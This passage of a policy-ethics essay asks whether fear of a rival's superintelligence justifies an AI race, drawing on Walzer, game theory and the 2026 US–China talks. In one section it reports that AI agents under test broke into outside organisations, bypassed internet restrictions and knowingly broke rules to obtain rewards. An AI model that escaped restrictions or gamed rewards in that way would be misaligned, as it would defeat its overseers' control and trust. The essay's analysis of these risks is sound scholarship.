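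In a preface written after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Walzer allowed more early action. He condemned the invasion, saying that governments must respond to the evil that others are doing, not the evil they are capable of. But he defended the embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones that had contained Iraq since 1991. He called these "force-short-of-war" and thought states could use them preventively against a brutal regime that had been aggressive or murderous before and might be again. Restrictions on selling chips to China are milder than any of these measures, so an advocate who wanted only such restrictions could rely on this passage without invoking supreme emergency.

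An all-out race would be much harder to fit under the same heading. Walzer relaxed his conditions because containment avoids the "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences" of war, which are what critics expect from rushing to build superintelligence. He also thought containment failed politically because the United States did nearly all the work alone, which made it easy for impatient leaders to abandon it for an invasion.

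### How a technology becomes a security threat

A government can claim an emergency only after someone has described a danger as a threat. In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars, known as the Copenhagen School, developed a theory of how this happens, which they called securitisation. Somebody with authority declares that a danger threatens the existence of something valued, such as a nation. If the intended audience accepts this, the issue moves out of ordinary politics, where people bargain and vote, and the government can take steps that it would otherwise have to justify or could not take at all. Without that acceptance, the declaration is only an attempt at securitisation. Wæver thought it was usually better to return an issue to ordinary politics.

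Trump's remark that there is no second place in AI, and Hegseth's order to weigh risks as if the country were at war, are attempts of this kind. Such attempts do not always succeed, and the two courts that heard Anthropic's case disagreed about how much weight to give the Pentagon's fears. Jinghan Zeng, who studies Chinese politics, applied the theory to China in 2021. He argued that the central government had presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local officials, companies, researchers and the public, and that this could undermine the government's own aims for AI.

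The theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat, but not whether they are right. Churchill was right when he persuaded his colleagues that Germany threatened Britain's existence, but the theory cannot show that. It does draw attention to choices that talk of a race conceals. Nina Tannenwald's history of nuclear weapons describes how officials seriously considered using them in the Korean War, whereas by the Gulf War of 1991 a taboo made their use nearly unthinkable. The weapons had become more powerful and varied by then, but attitudes towards them had also changed.

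Governments could also be more selective about what they call a threat. Cold War negotiators distinguished long-range strategic weapons from tactical battlefield ones, so they could limit one kind without settling everything about the other. A government might likewise treat AI that can design pathogens or break into power grids as a security matter and leave the rest to ordinary regulation. This is harder than it was with missiles, since the same general model may both translate letters and find security flaws. Even so, governments could then address specific dangers without claiming that all AI progress is a matter of survival, a claim that would call into question every rule that slows that progress.

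### An outcome decided before any war

Walzer's exception belongs to wartime because that is when communities usually face destruction. The best case for extending it to peacetime is that a country could lose its independence while still formally at peace if a technology let its owner disarm every rival in a few days. A government that waited for the first attack would already have lost. On this view, imminence should depend on how soon the last chance to act will pass, even if the attack itself is further off. Walzer's own work gives this some support. He accepted that an emergency could exist without a war in the case of deterrence, and his account of sufficient threat refers to the time in which a country "can still make choices". He also qualified his confidence that nuclear weapons would prevent a major war with the phrase "barring major technological breakthroughs", and superintelligence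 would be such a breakthrough.

This argument succeeds against anyone who says that peace alone rules out a supreme emergency. It does much less to show that there is one now, because a government would have to know roughly when its last chance will pass. Britain could tell from events. Its army had left France, and two years later Churchill could see that Russia and America had opened other ways to win. A government that bases its claim of emergency on a forecast has no such events to check it against. If the rival's breakthrough does not happen, officials can say that the programme prevented it or that it is still coming.

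The most serious objection to extending the exception to peacetime is that it would apply in so many ordinary years. Great powers always compete over some technology that might prove decisive, and each can usually find an expert who says that time is short. The United States could have invoked the exception for long-range missiles during the missile gap, and it could do so tomorrow for quantum computers. Only a government's own judgement would limit how often it used the exception.

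Governments also have more options in peacetime. Walzer thought the United States owed Japan an experiment in negotiation in 1945, even after more than three years of war. Washington and Beijing trade, keep embassies in each other's capitals and can propose an agreement on AI at any time.

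## Whether racing would avert the catastrophe or cause it

Walzer allowed an emergency measure only if nothing else would work and the measure made a large difference to the chance of escaping disaster. The British bombing of German cities may have failed this test because it achieved too little. An AI race could do worse, because a country that rushes to build superintelligence may cause a disaster at least as bad as the defeat it fears. Racing may also be unnecessary if both rivals would be safer holding back.

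### The wager in numbers

Suppose a hypothetical government is deciding whether to race. Its advisers estimate that if it holds back, there is a 40 percent chance that its rival will dominate it and a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ends human control. If it races, the chance of domination falls to 15 percent and the chance of catastrophe rises to 15 percent. The two outcomes cannot both happen.

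If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and domination as a loss of *d*, the expected loss is 0.40*d* + 0.05 from holding back and 0.15*d* + 0.15 from racing. Racing lowers the risk of domination by 25 percentage points and raises the risk of catastrophe by 10, so it has the lower expected loss only if domination is more than 10/25, or 0.4, times as bad as the catastrophe.

These figures assume that the rival does not react. If it speeds up as well, both sides will cut more corners, and the chance of catastrophe under racing might be 20 percent. Racing then adds 15 points to the risk of catastrophe, which raises the threshold to 0.6. If the rival's acceleration also keeps the chance of domination at 25 percent, racing lowers the risk of domination by only 15 points, the same amount it adds to the risk of catastrophe, so only someone who thinks domination is at least as bad as the catastrophe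 should race.

An advocate of racing could argue that holding back would not keep the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, because a rival that races regardless might lose control of its own AI. If the chance is 15 percent when the government holds back and 20 percent when it races, and the chances of domination remain 40 and 15 percent, the threshold falls to 0.2. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on what the rival would do if the government held back.

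*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a similar example. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that, if it stops, China will build one, leading to Chinese dominance or loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival counts these outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. If the whole 20 percent were the risk of Chinese dominance, the threshold would be 0.5.

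Nobody knows the value of *d*. Walzer thought the destruction of humanity worse than the loss of any community, which puts *d* below 1. Extinction would also kill the rival's people and everyone in neutral countries, and would end any hope of recovery. The permanent tyranny Aschenbrenner warns of would be worse than earlier conquests, so it deserves a higher *d*. But at the threshold the wager only breaks even, and Walzer required a large improvement in the odds.

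### Three dangers in succession

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions held by advocates of racing, and argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. On these assumptions, a country can win only by surviving three dangers in turn: war with another great power, loss of control over the AI, and the concentration of power at home.

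A war could start before anyone built a superintelligence. If an American superintelligence could disarm China and Russia, both would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories behind it while they still could. They might judge a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing. It might hide the project, which would be hard given the electricity, supplies and researchers involved. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the contest would be too close to leave any time for safety.

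Spying leads to a similar dilemma. If rivals can steal the research, they keep up, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race, in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war.

A war game is weak evidence of how real governments would act, and Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they would attack. Many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and few would attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But officials might risk an attack if they saw that an intelligence explosion had begun, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips.

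Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. They argue that the danger is greater if superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage, for two reasons. An AI that could overwhelm any army could also overwhelm the country that built it. The advantage would also probably have to come from a sudden leap, because rivals could match or sabotage slow progress. A sudden leap would leave little time to find out whether methods that controlled one system still work on a far stronger one.

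A country that kept control of its AI would still have to worry about the people in charge of the system. The company, official or agency that commanded a decisive advantage over China would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much more likely. A race would also require speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in how the system worked or whom it obeyed. Aschenbrenner has particular reason to worry about this, because he wants to race partly to preserve American checks and balances.

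Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the probability of these dangers, but a country has to survive all three, so its chances of surviving each one are multiplied together. A 90 percent chance of surviving each would give it a 73 percent chance of surviving all three, and an 80 percent chance would give it only about a 50 percent chance.

This argument applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who agrees with Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive has less to fear from a preventive attack, but also much less reason to race.

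### Why safe AI would not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related case in *Against racing to AGI*. They say advocates of racing rely on technical research to make AI safe, and they list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AI systems could pursue their own goals and take over. A person or group could use an obedient AI to seize power. A country could start a war to stop a rival's project. A series of smaller disruptions could weaken societies until they collapsed. Competition could lead people to gradually hand over control to AI systems, even if every system did what its owner wanted.

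Alignment research directly addresses only the danger of AI takeover. Reducing the other dangers depends partly on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build. Advances in computing do not make parliaments debate faster, and a race encourages companies and governments to hide what the public would need to know.

A race could also make technical safety research less useful. Much of this research consists of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and a test that reveals a danger helps only if the developer can then stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it.

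Advocates answer that safety researchers need powerful systems, both to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might reduce the benefits of slowing down. But the argument mainly supports building stronger systems at some point, and gives little reason to rush from each system to the next.

The authors then revise the scores in their version of the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers. They also lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because the winner might not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, or might lose control of its AI. With these scores, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

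But if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. The authors take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They think no government can be certain of this, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. They say only the order of the scores matters, so the table summarises their argument and adds no evidence for it.

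### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 working paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published in a journal in 2016, presents an early and influential mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

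A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it scores 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it hates to lose. When two teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. If it took more care, its rival would prefer to cut precautions and overtake the leader.

In the model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 has a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. An enmity of 1 means that a team thinks its rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, which extreme emergency arguments encourage people to believe. Disaster also becomes more likely as more teams join, and as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

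In this model, a catastrophe is never worse than total defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win and never causes a catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is a loss of *C*, which can be any size.

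Their formulas show how large *C* must be before a state prefers to pause. The table gives my rounded results for two equally capable states.

| Circumstances | Pauses if the rival also pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty about the technology | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
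| Loser keeps some of the benefits, little uncertainty | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6, even if they know it may end badly, and both pause if *C* is above 8.9. In between, each state prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause, and to race if it does not. Compared with a safe victory, defeat is a loss of 1 and catastrophe is a loss of 1 + *C*, so when *C* is 1.6, defeat is about 0.4 times as bad as catastrophe. This matches the threshold in the invented example.

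The position is harder for a state that is ahead. Suppose it has an 88 percent chance of winning if both sides behave alike, but only a 62 percent chance if it pauses while its rival races. If it raced too, its chance of a safe defeat would fall from 32 to 10 percent, but the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6 to 15 percent. The leader should then pause if *C* is above about 1.4, but the rival keeps racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the situation where *C* lies between these figures "Subversion". It is their model's strongest support for the fear that a careful country will hand its lead to a careless one.

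The paper concludes that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests and that governments are taking the danger more seriously. Its evidence for the second claim includes opinion polls, safety summits and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since rescinded. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. It treats each state as one person making one decision, and assumes that pausing removes all risk and that the race ends with the first winner. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Dung co-wrote this paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the paper with Rendall, so the three are not independent.

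Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. He models two rival countries deciding whether to deploy AGI, and assumes that the winner takes everything and that an unsafe AGI ruins both equally. Suppose deployment costs 1, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each country would lose 20 if it is unsafe. Each country's expected loss from ruin is then 4, whoever deploys. Because that loss is the same whether a country goes first or second, it prefers to go first whenever a safe AGI is worth more than 1.25.

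Once a country counts the risk of ruin, it expects to gain from deploying only if a safe AGI is worth more than 6.25. Rivals deploy whenever it is worth more than 1.25, so between these two values each deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss from ruin is 100 instead of 20, the lower value stays at 1.25 and the upper one rises to 26.25. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the suicide region without slowing the race.

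This result depends on assuming that if one country waits, the other deploys. If both waited, neither would be ruined, and both would do better than by deploying at a loss. In the suicide region, two countries that trusted each other would therefore wait. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. He contrasts it with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, which starts before the race does. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

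Even on Tan's assumptions, racing does not avert the catastrophe, because it changes who controls the AI if things go well but not the chance of ruin. A country might still have a selfish reason to go first, but it could not justify racing as a way to save the world.

It could make that claim if it thought its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". In the example above, suppose a country believes that its AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Being first then seems to be worth an extra 2, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy its AGI even if AGI had no other value. The people who most fear catastrophe and most trust themselves have the greatest incentive to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk.

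Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives. Developers could deposit money that they would lose if they deployed an AGI without independent safety certification. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each side would suffer from ruin, which Tan admits is impossible for a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still help. Rivals could also agree to share the benefits. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 44 percent of AGI's value would be enough. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model and proposes a voluntary scheme that would use the gains from the race to pay for faster safety research.

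These schemes are untested, and a government that expects to be conquered may not trust a promise to share. They still bear on whether racing is a last resort. Aschenbrenner proposes that America offer China the peaceful benefits of AI after winning the race. On Tan's reasoning, a credible offer would do more good before the race is decided, because it would weaken the motive to rush.

### Whether a lead buys safety

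Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a country well ahead has time to stop and work on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model supports him, because in it a larger lead allows the leader to take more precautions. If America could gain a long lead without making China speed up, and then used that lead to slow down, the world might be safer than in a close contest.

Rendall and colleagues doubt Aschenbrenner's assumptions about both China and the American government. They say he seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that America could then intimidate it into accepting safety rules or overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. A lead would improve safety only if America used it to slow down, and he also assumes that an American government would want to do so. Rendall and colleagues find, however, that the Trump administration has shown little concern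 about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

The other reply is that a country which holds back alone may give its lead away. The model by Roussel and colleagues shows that this is a real drawback. However, a country can protect its lead without racing or skipping safety tests, by guarding its models against theft and restricting sales of advanced chips. Katzke and Futerman similarly accept a general technological advantage over China as a goal, but distinguish it from a race to superintelligence. As long as such measures can preserve a lead, cutting safety work is not the last resort.

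### What the incidents of 2026 show

Events in 2026 gave both sides some evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Rendall and colleagues cite that summer's investigations as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get the rewards their training taught them to seek. These incidents happened in testing and did limited damage, so they do not show that people are about to lose control for good. But they happened at leading American companies, which suggests that being ahead also means facing the dangers first.

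Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more of its work after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved its planned release of a new model.

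The pauses undermine the claim that competition makes it impossible to stop. Companies that were competing hard still gave up two weeks, which is a small part of a lead of seven or eight months. The pauses also support Aschenbrenner's point that a leader has room to be careful. But the companies stopped only after their systems had escaped, and most of the pauses covered only part of their work.

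Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of the worst, will not end a race unless they lead people to change the incentives. The evidence so far is mixed. The incidents led the companies to slow down temporarily, and several of their leaders called for a slower pace. Trump rejected such calls in September, and the accord he signed later that month relied on voluntary promises.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

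The Manhattan Project, the Commission's model for an AGI programme, had to consider a similar danger. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's research in Chicago. Hans Bethe soon found errors in the reasoning that had made the danger look serious.

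Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he had thought it better to accept Nazi slavery "than to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Buck published this in 1959, and Katzke and Futerman quote it. He held this view while he believed that Germany might build the bomb first, a far more concrete threat than a Chinese superintelligence is today. Buck also wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later rejected that figure and said the reaction was impossible.

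Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the full calculation in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen could release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

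The physicists knew which reaction they feared and could estimate how much energy it would release and lose. AI developers have no accepted equation for whether a superintelligence will obey its makers, and expert opinion is a poor substitute. In surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues assign a 15 percent risk to a racing state, which is 50,000 times the limit of three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton.

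The physicists' check took a few people a modest amount of time while the rest of the project continued, and it did not require them to give up the bomb or trust Germany. A government that claimed an emergency over AI could do something similar by deciding in advance what level of risk would make it stop, and by asking scientists outside the programme to judge whether the risk was below that level. If the scientists could not tell, the government would not know whether racing was more likely to prevent a catastrophe or cause one.

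## What follows when both rivals claim an emergency

If fear of a Chinese superintelligence permits the United States to break ordinary limits, fear of an American one may permit China to do the same. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, asks whether the doctrine is neutral in war generally, so that a country's enemies could use it too. Walzer's text leaves room for that, because he asks what threatens a community, not what sort of government it has.

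A neutral doctrine of supreme emergency has ugly results. In early 1945 the Red Army was advancing into Germany, and over the next few years some 12 million Germans fled eastern Europe or were driven out. Primoratz counts the violent expulsion of a people from its land as a moral disaster. A neutral doctrine would therefore have given Hitler's government, which had started the war, grounds for killing enemy civilians if doing so had any chance of preventing the expulsion.

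Neutrality also lets two valid claims strengthen each other. If American emergency measures do endanger China's independence, China gains a better claim to emergency measures of its own, and those measures strengthen the American claim. Both governments could follow the doctrine scrupulously and end up in more danger than when they started.

Lund avoids the German case by reserving the exemption for the side with a just cause. But nearly every government at war thinks its cause is just, and no court settles the question during the war. This is partly why the Geneva Conventions bind both sides equally, since a rule that applied only to wrongdoers would restrain nobody. Lund's restriction also comes close to the sliding scale that Walzer rejected, which gives a side more freedom to do harm the better its cause is.

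It works even less well in peacetime, when neither country has attacked the other. Rawls's test depends on the kind of government a country has, so it would probably exclude China. A Chinese leader who learned that his country's survival did not count under the rules would have one more reason to fear an American victory.

Waldron reads Walzer as "thinking aloud" about what happens when the stakes rise so high that the circumstances that make restraint workable break down, not as proposing to change the laws of war. On this reading there is no permission, so nobody has to decide who holds it, but a government can no longer cite the doctrine to justify what it does. One of the circumstances Waldron has in mind is presumably each side's expectation that the other will keep to some limits, and a race could destroy that expectation long before anybody built a superintelligence.

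### How one side's precautions alarm the other

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. AI that finds software flaws meets the second condition, because the same model can help repair a power company's network or break into it.

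China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security across the board, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Two months later, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the American treasury secretary, Bessent, said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Each man cited the other country's models as a reason to strengthen his own side, and both may have been right about the danger.

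Restrictions on chips have a similar effect. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department limited remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The same week, Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang said on a tour of Jiangxi province that China must make breakthroughs wherever foreigners had it by the throat, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported.

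Asia Times (2026) had described a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent partly agreed, saying that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. The controls may still be worth having, since a shortage of chips seems to hold Chinese laboratories back. But a government that imposes them should not treat China's drive for its own chips as further proof of hostile intent.

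Emergency talk makes all this worse, because a rival has to guess how literally to take it. A Chinese official who reads Hegseth's order to weigh risks "as if we were at war" cannot be sure he meant it as an analogy for getting software approved. Amodei has written that democracies with superior AI might bring about an "eternal 1991", which Katzke and Futerman quote as the kind of remark that gives Beijing and Moscow reason to worry. Americans remember 1991 as the year they won the Cold War, but China's leaders have studied it ever since as a warning, because the Soviet Communist Party lost power that year.

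### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Whether mutual fear must end in a race depends on what each government wants most. The table shows the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to describe the racing view. The American score comes first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

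Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it would race even if it trusted the rival not to. Both therefore race and end up with 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if neither raced.

Katzke and Futerman think that the dangers of racing, which they take to be war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home, change the order of the scores. A government that cares most about survival would then rather hold back along with its rival than race alone. They call this a trust dilemma, and other writers call it a stag hunt. These are their numbers, again with the American score first. (The order in which they print the scores fits their argument only if the column player's comes first.)

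| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both sides hold back, and in the other, both race. States race only if they expect their rivals to.

The same payoffs can be used to calculate how much trust is necessary. If the United States thinks there is a probability *p* that China will hold back, it expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement, because the good outcome is so much better than the bad one.

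That conclusion also depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. Katzke and Futerman score this at 0, barely worse than a mutual race, which they score at 1. Suppose an American government believes that a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny, so it scores holding back alone at −20 and leaves the other scores unchanged. It should then hold back only if it is more than about 72 percent sure that China will. A government that claims a more extreme emergency therefore needs more trust in its rival before it can stop, while its emergency measures give the rival less reason to trust it.

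A trust dilemma also requires both governments to prefer holding back together to racing alone. If one would rather race alone, it will race, and the other will do best to race too. A government might prefer this because it wants dominance or because it dismisses the risk of losing control of AI. Trump has said that "negative forces" exaggerate the dangers of AI, which gives Beijing reason to doubt that he sees a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are rational and well informed, and do not claim to show that any real government is.

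### What Chinese officials say

Chen Yixin's September article is the closest a senior Chinese official has come to claiming an emergency. According to Mint, he called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and wrote that foreign adversaries could use it to threaten Communist Party rule, infrastructure, data and the armed forces. A threat to Party rule endangers a government, while Walzer required a danger to a people. Chen also does not appear to ask for any exemption from ordinary limits.

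Xi took a different line in his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He insisted on human control of AI and asked countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in the field and putting one country's security above others'. Mint interpreted this as a veiled attack on American chip controls.

In a 16 November article in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* (2026), Qing Yuan repeated both points and went further than Xi on the dangers. He wrote that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI going through an intelligence explosion might develop goals its makers did not intend and threaten human survival. He also warned that automated command systems shorten the time for military decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

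In the same article he blamed "individual countries" for treating all of AI as a security matter, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. He said this had eroded trust between the great powers and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. In effect he was describing a security dilemma, though he held one side responsible for it. He proposed building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

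Other officials have made similar appeals. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang, speaking in Wuzhen on 3 November, opposed stretching the concept of national security and building a "digital iron curtain". In September Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times.

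Chinese criticism of Washington has been sharper. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered American calls for a slowdown by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) quotes him and Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University. Xin thought that containing China was pushing safety out of American policy, and that AI rules should not lock in the leader's advantage.

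Beijing gives up little by making these statements. China is behind and short of chips, so a norm against stretching the concept of national security would mostly constrain the United States. Xi's own doctrine of "comprehensive national security", which dates from 2014, covers the economy and culture as well as defence. Official speeches are also not enough to establish whether China is racing. Still, a government preparing its people for an emergency race would hardly tell them in the party's main journal that AI might threaten human survival and that rivals should build trust.

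Both countries may want mutual restraint but disagree about which kind. Amodei wants democracies to slow down but stay ahead by keeping chips from China, and Xi objects to those controls. Neither table shows this disagreement, because each has a single box for mutual restraint. In practice there are many possible agreements, some better for Washington and some for Beijing, and a quarrel over which to choose could leave both countries racing when neither wants to.

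### The missile gap

The American fear of a "missile gap" between 1957 and 1961 shows that a government can sincerely believe it faces an emergency when it does not. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. That December, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have up to 10 prototype long-range missiles by mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

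The 1958 forecast described what Soviet industry could build, and the agencies had little evidence of what it was building. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower had photographs from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union that gave him reason to doubt the missile gap, but he could not publish them without admitting to the flights, so his critics kept believing in it. Even the reduced estimate of 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961 was probably too high, since later accounts put the number of Soviet long-range missiles ready to fire at about four.

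Kennedy won the presidency partly on the issue of a supposed Soviet missile lead. Although his officials soon learned that the lead did not exist, he sped up American missile production, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that America was far ahead. The following year Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to offset the American lead and partly to protect Cuba from invasion. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had contributed to the American buildup, and the Soviet response brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

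Building missiles in response was legal, and defending it would not have required Walzer's doctrine. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before the date the CIA thought most likely. But the forecast of 500 missiles is a good reason to distrust an estimate that treats what a rival could do as evidence of what it is doing.

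Satellites ended fears of a missile gap because they let the United States count Soviet launchers without Soviet permission. Katzke and Futerman hope for something similar with AI, since a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that are visible from space. They draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a rival is keeping its word without exposing military secrets, and often no arrangement does both.

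According to later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, agreements have the best chance when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not widely used across the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that ordinary AI meets neither condition. They think a project to build superintelligence would meet both, provided governments kept it in separate data centres from those running everyday military AI. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. It may already be changing, because a laboratory can use the same chips to serve customers and to run the AI agents that do its research.

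### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. After their May summit in Beijing, China's foreign ministry said the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, in Washington, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

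The third meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and lasted about an hour. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. The same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements, and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

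Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The agreement was a notable change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China catch up, though it involved only two governments, unlike the global scheme he had rejected the day before.

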